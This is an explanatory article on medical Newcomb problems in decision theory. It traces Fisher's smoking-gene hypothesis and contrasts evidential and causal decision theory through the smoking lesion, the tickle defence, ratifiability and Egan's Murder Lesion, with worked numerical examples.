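# Medical Newcomb problems: decisions in which one hidden cause produces both a choice and a bad outcome

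## The smoking gene and the first cases built on it

A medical Newcomb problem is a decision in which a bodily condition, such as a gene or a lesion, makes a person more likely both to choose an act and to suffer a bad outcome, although neither causes the other. Because the condition is a common cause of the act and the outcome, the two tend to occur together. Philosophers use such cases to test theories of rational choice, mainly to challenge evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks acts by how good the news of having done them would be. Its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), ranks acts by their expected effects. In the standard example, the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless and a lesion or gene causes both smoking and cancer. The idea behind this example began as a serious medical proposal.

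### Fisher's hypothesis

Around 1950 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of people in hospital for other reasons. According to the statistics blog StatsChat (2013), the cancer patients were much more likely to be heavy smokers. R. A. Fisher, an eminent statistician and geneticist who smoked heavily, never accepted that this settled whether smoking causes lung cancer.

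In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, letters to the *British Medical Journal*, Fisher (1957) described two ways in which smoking and lung cancer could be correlated without smoking causing the cancer. An early stage of the disease might lead people to smoke, or a person's genotype (their genetic make-up) might influence both the habit and the disease. Evidence from other cancers gave the genetic idea some support. Strains of mice differ in the tumours they develop, and the gene for blood group A makes stomach cancer more likely in people. Fisher conceded that genes could not explain the large rise in lung cancer over the decades, but he denied that smoking explained it either.

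A year later, in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported the smoking habits of adult male twins in Germany. Identical twins share a genotype, so if genes influence smoking, their habits should be more alike than those of fraternal twins, who do not. Of 51 identical pairs, 33 had wholly similar habits, 6 differed slightly and 12 (24 percent) differed distinctly. Of 31 fraternal pairs, 11 had wholly similar habits and 16 (about half) differed distinctly.

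A columnist in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on more twins, mostly female. Smoking habits were similar in 44 of the 53 identical pairs, but in only half of the 18 fraternal pairs. Of the 27 identical pairs separated at birth or shortly after, only 4 differed in their smoking, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who had grown up together, so copying could hardly explain the similarity.

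The twin data were decent evidence that genes influence smoking, but they included no information about who developed cancer. Fisher only expected that people with different smoking genotypes would also differ in their cancer rates. If smoking is harmless and smokers develop cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, a gene that explains the whole correlation must be at least ten times as common among smokers. According to StatsChat, later twin studies and studies that measured genotypes directly found that genetic differences contributed too little to explain the correlation. Animal experiments also showed that smoke can cause cancer. Stolley (1991) reviewed the episode in *When Genius Errs* and judged Fisher's analysis flawed.

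Geneticists eventually found something faintly like Fisher's gene. Variants in the 15q25 region of chromosome 15 are associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* found no significant link to cancer among people who had never smoked, which suggests that the variants do most of their harm by making people smoke more. How much of the harm comes through smoking is uncertain. *Role of Nicotine Dependence on the Relationship between Variants in the Nicotinic Receptor Genes and Risk of Lung Adenocarcinoma* attributed only about 15 percent of the variants' association with adenocarcinoma, a common form of lung cancer, to nicotine dependence.

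Decision theorists did not need Fisher's hypothesis to be true, because they could stipulate it and ask what a person who believed it should do. By the time of Brad Armendt's dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), "Fisher's smoking gene problem" was already among the well-known counterexamples to evidential theories.

### Two ways to score an act

Suppose you enjoy smoking, would much rather not have cancer, and believe Fisher's story. You do not know whether you have the gene. Should you smoke?

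Both theories tell you to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan says roughly that EDT favours the act you would be happiest to learn you had done, while CDT favours the act most likely to bring about good results.

EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that you do act a, and u(a, o) is the utility of doing a and getting o, the evidential score of an act is

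V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × u(a, o)

CDT first separates out everything relevant that your act cannot influence. Call each complete way those background facts might be k. In the smoking case, there are just two: you have the gene or you lack it. You work out how well the act would do under each k, and then average the results using your present probability for each k:

U(a) = Σₖ P(k) × Σₒ P(o | a, k) × u(a, o)

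The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two quantities in 1978. They used "value" for V, which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and "utility" for U, which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. Their formula for U used the probabilities of statements such as "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer", an idea that Robert Stalnaker had suggested in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. The formula above follows the versions that Brian Skyrms and Lewis developed soon afterwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the versions give the same advice whenever their background assumptions hold. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow traces their differences, which don't affect the smoking case, to how much each author took to be settled about what would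 happen if you acted otherwise.

In most decisions, V and U agree. Studying for an exam, for example, is evidence that you will pass and also helps you pass. V and U differ when an act is evidence of something it does not affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, you should be more confident that the second will too, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

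### The smoking lesion with numbers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have the lesion. Eighty percent of carriers smoke, compared with 20 percent of non-carriers. Ninety percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100. The figures for the group are as follows.

| Group | People | Cancer cases | Average utility |
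|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers who smoke | 400 | 360 | −80 |
| Carriers who abstain | 100 | 90 | −90 |
| Non-carriers who smoke | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Non-carriers who abstain | 400 | 40 | −10 |

There are 500 smokers, and 370 of them get cancer, so the probability of cancer given smoking is 0.74. Of the 500 abstainers, 130 get cancer, a probability of 0.26. The evidential scores are therefore

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.74 × 100 = −64

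V(abstain) = 0 − 0.26 × 100 = −26

EDT recommends abstaining, and by a wide margin. The pleasure of smoking would have to be worth more than 48 before the recommendation changed.

A follower of CDT begins from the fact that half the population has the lesion and that smoking does not alter who has it. The probability of cancer is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either act:

U(smoke) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

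U(abstain) = 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −50

CDT recommends smoking by a margin of 10 units, the value of smoking. The margin is the same however likely you think it is that you have the lesion, because smoking leaves both carriers (−80 against −90 in the table) and non-carriers (0 against −10) 10 units better off. Smokers do worse on average only because most of them are carriers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

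The disagreement remains when the lesion is rarer or less powerful. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti 2009) gives a version in which the gene occurs in 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers, nearly every carrier develops cancer, and almost nobody else does. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, the evidential scores are −19 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. CDT still favours smoking, whatever the agent believes about their own genes.

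### Conditioning and intervening

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws a causal graph of this problem, which makes it possible to say exactly where the two calculations differ. Arrows run from the lesion to both smoking and cancer, and from each of those to utility, since both affect how well the person's life goes. Sjölander also allows an arrow from smoking to cancer, to cover the case where smoking does some harm. The standard problem leaves that arrow out.

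Without a direct causal link from smoking to cancer, the two are connected only through the lesion. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer, meaning that once you know whether someone has the lesion, learning whether they smoke gives you no further information about their risk.

Conditioning means revising your probabilities, including those of an event's causes, when you learn that the event has happened. When you condition on smoking, you reason backwards from effect to cause, and your probability of having the lesion rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Then you reason forwards from the lesion to cancer. Conditioning on abstaining lowers the probability of the lesion to 0.2 in the same way.

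Intervening means setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, you erase the arrow from the lesion to smoking and set the smoking variable to "smokes" or "abstains". Because the lesion no longer affects whether the person smokes, smoking is no evidence about the lesion, whose probability stays at 0.5. In Sjölander's notation, an EDT agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the expected utility among people who in fact do a. A CDT agent picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the expected utility if something outside the system made people do a.

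Here are both calculations again, using the average utilities from the table.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (EDT) | 0.8 × (−80) + 0.2 × 0 = −64 | 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × (−10) = −26 |
| Intervening (CDT) | 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 0 = −40 | 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−10) = −50 |

Each column contains the same two utilities in both rows. The first row weights them by the probability of the lesion given the act, and the second by the prior probability of the lesion. In this example, the two theories differ only in these weights, since the biology and the agent's preferences are the same under both.

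CDT's numbers measure what would happen if all 1,000 people were made to take the same option. Left alone, they average −45. The average would rise to −40 if a law made them all smoke and fall to −50 if it made them all abstain. The same 500 people would get cancer under either law, but if everyone abstained, nobody would have the pleasure of smoking.

An evidentialist can accept all of this arithmetic and still ask whether choosing is like obeying such a law. The example stipulates that the lesion influences people's choices, including yours, so the evidentialist can ask why you should ignore what your choice reveals. Causalists answer that this information, however sound, is useless for deciding what to do, since nothing you do now can remove a lesion. The tickle defence instead holds that your choice would tell you nothing you did not already know from your own desires.

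### Newcomb's problem and Nozick's son

The cases get their name from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if they predicted you would take it alone, and left it empty if they predicted you would take both. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, as in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the evidential score is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so EDT recommends taking one. CDT recommends taking two, since the money is already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. This argument for taking both relies on dominance, the principle of choosing an act that does better than its rival however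 the background facts turn out.

In the same essay, Nozick described a man who knows that one of two men is his father, but not which. One candidate died of an inherited disease, and the son will die of it too if that man is his father. That candidate also carried a gene that disposes people to choose an intellectual life. The other candidate had neither the disease nor the gene. The son is deciding whether to become an academic or a professional athlete, and he would somewhat prefer to be an academic.

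Choosing the university would be evidence that the son has the gene, and so that he has the wrong father. Nozick thought it would be absurd for him to take up sport to make this less likely, because who his father is was settled long ago. The son should choose the career he prefers. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning is sound when acts do not influence the background facts, even if the two are correlated, and he favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He also noticed that the son's preference for academic life seems to be just as strong evidence of the gene as choosing it would be, and that the son knows his preference before he decides. This weakens the example, and Nozick admitted in a footnote that it was unclear how to repair the details.

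### Solomon's throne and Skyrms's breakfast

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 case concerns King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife but wants far more to keep his throne. He has read that kings are either charismatic or uncharismatic, depending on their genes and early childhood, and that an adult cannot change type. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and seldom lose their thrones to revolts, while uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and often do. The uncharismatic kings' ignoble bearing causes the revolts, and their unjust acts play no part. Solomon does not know which type he is.

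Sending for the woman would be unjust, which would be a sign that the king lacks charisma and faces a revolt. Under EDT, he should therefore abstain. Gibbard and Harper held that this is a mistake, given what he wants, because abstaining would be welcome news about his character but would do nothing to prevent a revolt. They concluded that a rational agent maximises U, not V. The story involves no disease, but it has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with charisma in place of the gene.

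Skyrms moved the problem back into medicine in 1980. In his story, a lesion in the artery wall causes hardening of the arteries, and people who develop the lesion start to eat more cholesterol. Researchers had mistaken the diet for the cause. The story differs from the smoking case because the extra cholesterol slows the lesion's progress, though it makes no difference to the arteries of people without the lesion.

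Someone who believes all this is offered eggs Benedict for breakfast. Eating them would be a sign of the lesion, so an evidentialist who dreads that news may refuse. Skyrms thought the rational person would accept. Refusing looks especially bad in his version because the eggs would help people who have the lesion. In the smoking case, following EDT means giving up a pleasure, but here a carrier also gives up a treatment.

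### Why the medical cases seemed clearer

Newcomb's original puzzle could never refute EDT by itself, because too many people think EDT gives the right answer. Nozick reported that people divided almost evenly and that many on each side thought the other side was being silly. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0 percent choosing both boxes and 31.2 percent choosing one.

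The smoking lesion draws far less disagreement. Wolfgang Schwarz writes in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice, and Sjölander chose the case as a running example because it is relatively uncontroversial. This is partly because the case is familiar: readers know what a gene is and have often heard that correlation is not causation. A near-perfect predictor of human choices, by contrast, can make them suspect something odd about cause and effect.

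Newcomb's problem and the smoking case also differ in whether training yourself beforehand would help. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Defenders of CDT can grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that it would be rational to train yourself beforehand to take one box, since the predictor would detect the training and fill the box accordingly. Abstainers in the smoking case also do better on average than smokers, −26 against −64, but training yourself to abstain wouldn't give you their advantage. They do better because most of them were born without the gene, and training doesn't change your genes.

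## The tickle defence: what an agent's own desires reveal

EDT advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem because smoking is evidence of the lesion. How much evidence it gives a particular person depends on what she already knows about herself, and so on how the lesion causes people to smoke. The usual story omits this mechanism. It is more plausible that the lesion makes people want to smoke than that it controls their movements directly, since then they would have no decision to make.

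People can usually tell when they want a cigarette. Before deciding whether to smoke, a woman can infer whether she probably has the lesion from the presence or absence of this urge, the "tickle". Smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT has no reason to advise against it. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* calls this "tickle defence" the standard reply on EDT's behalf.

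In the earlier group of 1,000 people, suppose the lesion gives 80 percent of carriers an urge to smoke, while 20 percent of non-carriers have the urge for other reasons. Of the 500 people with the urge, 400 have the lesion. Nearly all 500 smoke, and the few who resist do so for reasons unrelated to the lesion. A woman who notices the urge should therefore put her chance of having the lesion at 80 percent whether or not she smokes. Her chance of cancer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 either way:

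V(smoke, given the urge) = 10 − 0.74 × 100 = −64

V(abstain, given the urge) = 0 − 0.74 × 100 = −74

EDT now recommends smoking, by the same 10 units as CDT. The score for smoking has not changed, because the smokers were the people with the urge. The score for abstaining has fallen from −26 to −74, because the old figure described abstainers in general, most of whom never had the urge and don't have the lesion. A woman with the urge is no less likely to have the lesion if she resists it. Someone without the urge has a 20 percent chance of the lesion, and if she would enjoy smoking just as much, EDT gives her −16 for smoking and −26 for abstaining.

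EDT can recommend smoking even if the urge does not screen off the lesion perfectly. Each percentage point added to the probability of the lesion lowers expected utility by 0.8 units because of the cancer risk. EDT therefore recommends smoking unless the lesion is more than 12.5 percentage points more common among smokers with the urge than among abstainers with the urge. If the pleasure of smoking were worth 1 unit instead of 10, the threshold would be only 1.25 points, and she would need to know herself much better for the defence to work.

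### Eells's general argument

A common cause need not produce anything as noticeable as a craving. It might work through a mild preference or a belief. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), the philosopher Ellery Eells therefore replaced the urge with what came to be called a metatickle, a proposition describing the agent's beliefs and desires. His argument has four premises:

1. The common cause leads a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act her best option.
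2. She believes that this is how it works.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are when she chooses.
4. She believes that the common cause has no significant effect on how she reasons from those beliefs and desires to a choice.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) quotes Eells's statement of the first two. The fourth is easy to overlook. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) quotes Eells's reason for it: the agent expects whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, to overwhelm any influence of the common cause on her reasoning.

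Khan also sets out the steps from these premises to EDT's agreement with CDT. Let T be the metatickle, C the lesion, A smoking and S cancer. If the lesion influences smoking only through T, then once T is given, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to smoke:

P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

The agent knows T, so her probability for T is 1 and she can leave it out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not C)

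Probabilistic independence runs both ways. If the lesion makes no difference to the probability of smoking, smoking makes no difference to the probability of the lesion:

P(C | A) = P(C | not A)

In the standard story the lesion is the only link between smoking and cancer, so smoking is no longer evidence of cancer either:

P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

With these probabilities, the evidential score V equals the causal score U for each act. The agent does not have to reason about causes while deciding, although she used a causal belief about the lesion to reach the first equation. A lesion that changed her decision rule would make that equation false, and some later cases include such a lesion.

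Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, assuming that something in the agent's mind allows the predictor to forecast her choice. Whether that assumption holds depends on how one describes the problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts a problem as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing participants know, including an initial inclination to take one box, should change how accurate they think the prediction is, given their choice. This condition rules out a tickle by definition. The smoking lesion problem has no such condition, so the tickle defence is easier to make there.

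### Jeffrey's ratifiable acts

Eells left EDT's rule unchanged and argued that it would recommend the right act to a sufficiently self-aware agent. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel distinguishes arguments about what EDT recommends to an ideal agent from conservative revisions of the theory. Richard Jeffrey made such a revision in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, the book that had given EDT its standard form. Newcomb's problem and similar examples had convinced him that the act with the highest V is not always the right choice.

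Jeffrey's new advice was to judge your options from the standpoint of "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen", a phrase that Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, quotes. An act that passes is ratifiable: it still looks best on the supposition that you have finally decided on it. Jeffrey gave no formal definition. In the one that Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, uses, an act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

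Σₖ P(k | a) × u(a, k) ≥ Σₖ P(k | a) × u(b, k)

Here k ranges over the background facts the agent cannot influence, and u(a, k) is the expected utility of doing a when k holds. Both sides use the probabilities the agent would have after deciding on a. With the original smoking figures, and an agent who does not know of any urge, the test gives these results.

| Decision supposed | Chance of the lesion | Smoke | Abstain |
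|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.8 | −64 | −74 |
| Abstain | 0.2 | −16 | −26 |

A woman who supposes she has decided to smoke still prefers smoking. If she supposes she has decided to abstain, she concludes that she probably lacks the lesion, so she again prefers smoking. Only smoking is therefore ratifiable, although abstaining has the better evidential score (−26 against −64). Abram Demski later used the same test in his smoking robots case.

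The top right-hand entry, −74, is the value of abstaining for someone who has decided to smoke. If deciding to smoke and smoking are the same event, nobody ever abstains after deciding to smoke, so EDT has no conditional probability to use. Skyrms's definition avoids this problem by scoring the alternatives with U, but using U requires first sorting the facts into those the agent can influence and those she cannot, which takes causal judgement. To use only evidential probabilities, Jeffrey needed a gap between the final decision and the act, with some chance that the act would not follow. He also needed the decision to screen off the act from the lesion, so that someone who failed to carry out her decision would learn nothing about the lesion from the failure.

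The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a case in which failures to carry out a choice are informative. In his example, which *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses, two prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other. Each thinks that either of them might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and that their tendencies to slip are correlated. Since slips do not come from beliefs, desires or deliberation alone, self-knowledge cannot remove this correlation, and EDT again gives the advice that Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

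The smoking lesion case can be altered in the same way. Suppose that 1 percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers who decide to smoke fail to do so. Among people who decide to smoke, the chance of having the lesion is about 81 percent for those who do smoke and 29 percent for those who don't. The evidential scores are about −65 for smoking and −33 for abstaining, so smoking fails an evidential version of Jeffrey's test. This also challenges Eells's first premise, because the lesion now influences the act in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs and desires.

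Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), replies that a person who may slip is really choosing whether to try to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the lesion, even if actually smoking is. Schwarz finds this convincing, and it does protect the tickle defence against the problem of slips. It helps ratifiability less, because that test requires a possible difference between what the agent chooses and what she does, and there is none when she chooses only whether to try.

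Jeffrey came to see ratifiability as problematic. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he analysed Newcomb problems in terms of how a person's probability judgements change. He eventually argued that such problems are not decisions, because someone with so much evidence about how her acts are correlated with the state of the world cannot regard herself as choosing freely.

### Can deliberation do the work?

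An agent's beliefs change as she deliberates, so Eells's third premise needs to specify which beliefs she knows. Jeffrey had answered in 1981 that she acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act gives her no further evidence. Huttegger objects that neither Jeffrey nor Eells explained how she reaches that state. Skyrms had tried to model the process in the 1980s, using Newcomb's problem, and found that she might not reach it.

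In Skyrms's model, the agent shifts her confidence towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential score. As she approaches certainty about what she will do, her acts become weaker evidence about the background facts. In the smoking case, an undecided agent starts with the chance of the lesion 60 percentage points higher given smoking than given abstaining. Abstaining looks better, so she leans towards it. The gap shrinks as she becomes surer, and at 12.5 points the two acts have equal scores. If she leaned any further towards abstaining, smoking would look better, so she stays there, fairly confident that she will abstain but never certain. Only an agent who starts out nearly sure that she will smoke ends up certain of smoking.

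Eells responded with a different model, in which the agent feels some urgency to reach a decision and therefore avoids getting stuck. Huttegger thinks this goes beyond EDT, since neither the agent's beliefs nor her preferences determine how urgently she wants to decide. In his own model, the correlation fades as she learns about her inclinations, whether or not she is close to a decision. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation then leads her to take both boxes from almost any starting point.

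This repairs the third premise only by assuming that reflection eventually removes the correlation. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, as van Fraassen's prisoners do. Khan extends Huttegger's method to a problem in which each act looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. He finds that the two theories agree in this case only under further, questionable assumptions.

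### Agents who do not know their own desires

David Lewis was willing to grant that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, provided that full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he objected that people without it also need advice. His 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory* criticizes EDT for recommending "an irrational policy" of managing the news. For example, if a woman cannot tell whether she has the urge, her options keep their original scores, −64 and −26, and EDT recommends that she give up a harmless pleasure. Lewis's objection challenges only the third premise, and it is hard to dismiss because people often misjudge what they want.

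Ahmed's defence of EDT uses a simplified version of Eells's argument. He assumes that the lesion affects the choice only through the agent's current beliefs and desires, much as addictive drugs create a desire for more. He also assumes that she knows enough about those beliefs and desires that her act gives her no further evidence about them. He concludes that EDT and CDT recommend the same act in realistic medical cases. The only realistic cases in which he accepts that they disagree are versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. Schwarz notes that neither theory's recommendation is obviously wrong in those cases. Ahmed regards Newcomb's problem itself as science fiction.

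Ahmed responds to worries about self-knowledge by suggesting that an agent who did not know her own beliefs and desires could not apply a decision theory. Schwarz thinks this is confused. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that maximises expected utility given the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she can do that without being able to report them. Ahmed himself treats beliefs and desires as a summary of a person's pattern of preferences, and a person can have such a pattern without knowing what it is.

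Ahmed also suggests that the agent could gain the missing knowledge by deliberating, since as she decides to smoke she becomes confident that she will, and so learns about her desire. Schwarz replies that she learns this too late. Until she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, it is no longer news, but by then she has made up her mind and the evidential score of abstaining is undefined.

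Another of Ahmed's arguments requires less self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT recommends abstaining, and you know both that smoking would be worse news than abstaining and that, if you abstain, this will be your reason. When you abstain, you learn only that you respond to bad news, as a follower of EDT would. That is no evidence about whether you have the lesion. So smoking would not be worse news than abstaining, which contradicts what you were supposed to know. The argument needs Eells's fourth premise, because if the lesion affected people's willingness to follow EDT, abstaining for this reason would be evidence about whether you have it.

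Schwarz answers with a more detailed version of the smoking case. The gene causes a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. They all smoke, which is rational for them. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. You would mildly enjoy smoking and strongly prefer not to have cancer. If you abstain, you can be confident that you lack the gene.

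Suppose all 500 carriers and 100 of the non-carriers in the earlier group smoke. For someone with your preferences, the evidential scores are about −67 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so EDT advises abstaining, while CDT advises smoking. The gene still works entirely through desire, so Eells's first premise holds. His third premise fails, and so does the first thing Ahmed's argument assumes you know, because carriers wouldn't count smoking as bad news overall and, for all you know, you are a carrier.

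Schwarz is not completely sure that this case is coherent. Even if it is, Ahmed could call it unrealistic. Schwarz replies that many psychological theories hold that unknown desires drive people's choices, and that a coherent case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice would count against EDT even if the case never happened. The second reply is stronger, because EDT is a theory of what it is rational to do in any decision, so its defenders cannot restrict it to realistic ones.

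### Price's argument from the agent's point of view

Huw Price, a philosopher who explains causation in terms of what it is like to be an agent, defends evidential decision theory (EDT) without relying on what people know about their desires. According to Schwarz, Price argued in 1992 that you cannot coherently believe that your choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem while denying that it affects what is there. On this view, if you treat an act as yours to decide, you must regard it as influencing anything it gives you reason to expect.

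In the smoking lesion case, Price's view implies that a woman who is sure that smoking cannot affect the lesion should not treat her own smoking as evidence that she has it. Statistics about other people describe smoking from an outsider's point of view and do not determine which probabilities she should use when deciding. EDT then recommends smoking even if she does not know what she desires, so Lewis's objection does not apply to this defence.

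It is difficult to justify the step from the outsider's probabilities to the agent's. In the story, the lesion influences people's choices, including hers, and an outsider who saw her light a cigarette would rightly become more confident that she had it. If she may ignore this because she is choosing freely, she is treating her act much as CDT does when it removes the link from the lesion to smoking. Price can accept the resemblance because he holds that causal probabilities are a kind of evidential probability. A critic can reply that he has reached CDT's advice by building causation into the evidence.

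### A case with nothing to condition on

Vassend makes a similar complaint in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022). If defenders of EDT may choose their conditional probabilities however they like, they can copy CDT's probabilities and the dispute disappears. Vassend disputes the general idea that EDT can reproduce any sound causal reasoning by conditioning on confounders, which are factors, like the lesion, that affect both an act and an outcome. Vassend accepts that the tickle defence deals with the smoking gene, so the complaint does not challenge Eells's premises.

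Vassend's example is a computer that mostly works but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairs, so you should leave it alone. The reason can be seen in a simple model where the machine works when two parts are in the same position. The first part is equally likely to be in either position, and the second normally matches it 90 percent of the time, so the machine works 90 percent of the time if you leave it alone. If you force the second part into a fixed position, it matches the first only half the time, and the machine works only half the time.

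It seems obvious that leaving the machine alone does not change the probability that it will work, and that interfering lowers it. Vassend argues that EDT cannot accept both claims. An evidential agent's overall probability that the machine will work is an average of the probabilities that it will work given each thing she might do, weighted by how likely she is to do it. If one of those probabilities equals the average and all the others are lower, the average must be lower than itself. No confounder links her choice to the machine, so she cannot remove the contradiction by conditioning on one.

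EDT still gives the right advice here. If the agent thinks she has an 80 percent chance of leaving the machine alone, her overall probability that it will work is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving it alone raises this to 0.9, and interfering lowers it to 0.5. Vassend objects that doing nothing must then make her more confident in the machine, and that she cannot base her initial confidence simply on how often it has worked before. CDT avoids this by using one set of probabilities for the undisturbed machine and another for each way of interfering.

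The contradiction also depends on her assigning a nonzero probability to interfering, an assumption that Vassend's proof does not state. If she is certain that she will leave the machine alone, her overall probability is 0.9 and both claims can be true, but someone who is still deciding is unlikely to have that certainty.

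## Murder Lesion, the two sodas and the chewing gum

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking leaves people 10 units better off whether or not they have the lesion. In Andy Egan's 2007 version, the lesion also makes the act turn out badly, so whether the act is a good idea depends on whether the agent has the lesion. This makes the common cause a problem for CDT rather than EDT.

### Murder Lesion

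Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She has practised with her rifle and expects to hit him if she fires. She also knows of a brain lesion that tends both to make people attempt murder and to spoil their aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss. A miss would be much worse for Mary than not firing.

Suppose a hit is worth +10, a miss −50 and holding fire 0. Mary will certainly miss if she has the lesion and certainly hit if she doesn't. Where p is her credence (her degree of belief) that she has it, CDT's score for shooting is

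U(shoot) = (1 − p) × 10 + p × (−50) = 10 − 60p

Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion. If her probability p of having it is 10 percent, shooting scores +4 and CDT recommends it. But most people who decide to shoot have the lesion, so deciding to shoot would be evidence that she has it too. If that evidence raises p to 80 percent, shooting scores −38 and CDT recommends against it. The two acts are equally good when p is one sixth.

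A decision not to shoot is no more stable. If it lowered p to 5 percent, shooting would look better than it did at the start.

| Mary's state of mind | Credence in the lesion | Shoot | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has decided to hold fire | 5% | +7 | 0 |
| Undecided, but doubts she will shoot | 10% | +4 | 0 |
| Evenly balanced | 16.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Has decided to shoot | 80% | −38 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable, since each looks worse than the other once Mary has settled on it. EDT still recommends that she not shoot, because it assigns shooting an expected utility of −38.

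Egan thought it obviously irrational for Mary to shoot. He described a similar case, the Psychopath Button, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press the button.

Egan still rejected EDT after considering these cases, because he thought the older examples had refuted it. According to the blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), he showed that nobody had yet adequately formalised the principle of doing what is most likely to bring about the best results.

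### Deliberating until credences settle

The score of +4 applies to someone who expects not to shoot. As Mary starts to favour shooting, she gains evidence that she has the lesion, and CDT has to use her new credence. Several causalists therefore reply that Egan applies CDT too early in Mary's deliberation. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon names Frank Arntzenius, James Joyce and Brad Armendt as the champions of this approach.

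As Khan describes it, Joyce's version resembles Skyrms's model of deliberation, except that the agent shifts her confidence towards the act with the higher causal score. She stops when the two acts have equal utility.

With the figures in the table, Mary begins with about a 7 percent chance of shooting. Shooting looks better, so the chance rises, and her credence in the lesion rises with it. At about a 16 percent chance of shooting, her credence in the lesion reaches one sixth and both acts are worth 0. If the chance rose any further, holding fire would look better and the chance would fall again.

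It is less clear what she should then do. Schwarz discusses the idea that a rational agent ought to be undecided in an unstable problem like the Psychopath Button, and that decision theory therefore recommends a state of mind instead of an act. Joyce and Arntzenius allow a mixed act, in which the agent lets a chance device with the right probabilities choose for her.

Without the chance device, people who regard shooting as a fair gamble lose heavily when they take it. Suppose 1,000 people in Mary's position all reach the balance point, and about 156 of them then shoot. If the lesion still influences who shoots, 80 percent of the shooters have it, so about 125 miss and 31 hit, for an average payoff of −38 each. If the device picks the shooters, only a sixth of them have the lesion, so about 26 miss and 130 hit, and the gains exactly cancel the losses.

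Deliberation thus explains why CDT doesn't firmly recommend that Mary shoot, but it doesn't establish Egan's verdict that she should not. At the balance point both acts have utility 0, so CDT permits either. A mixed act can't break the tie in favour of not shooting, since its utility is only an average of the utilities of the acts it mixes. A causalist can reply that anyone who had decided to shoot would know it, would conclude that she had an 80 percent chance of having the lesion, and would lower the rifle. This reply works for an agent who has time to notice her decision before she acts on it.

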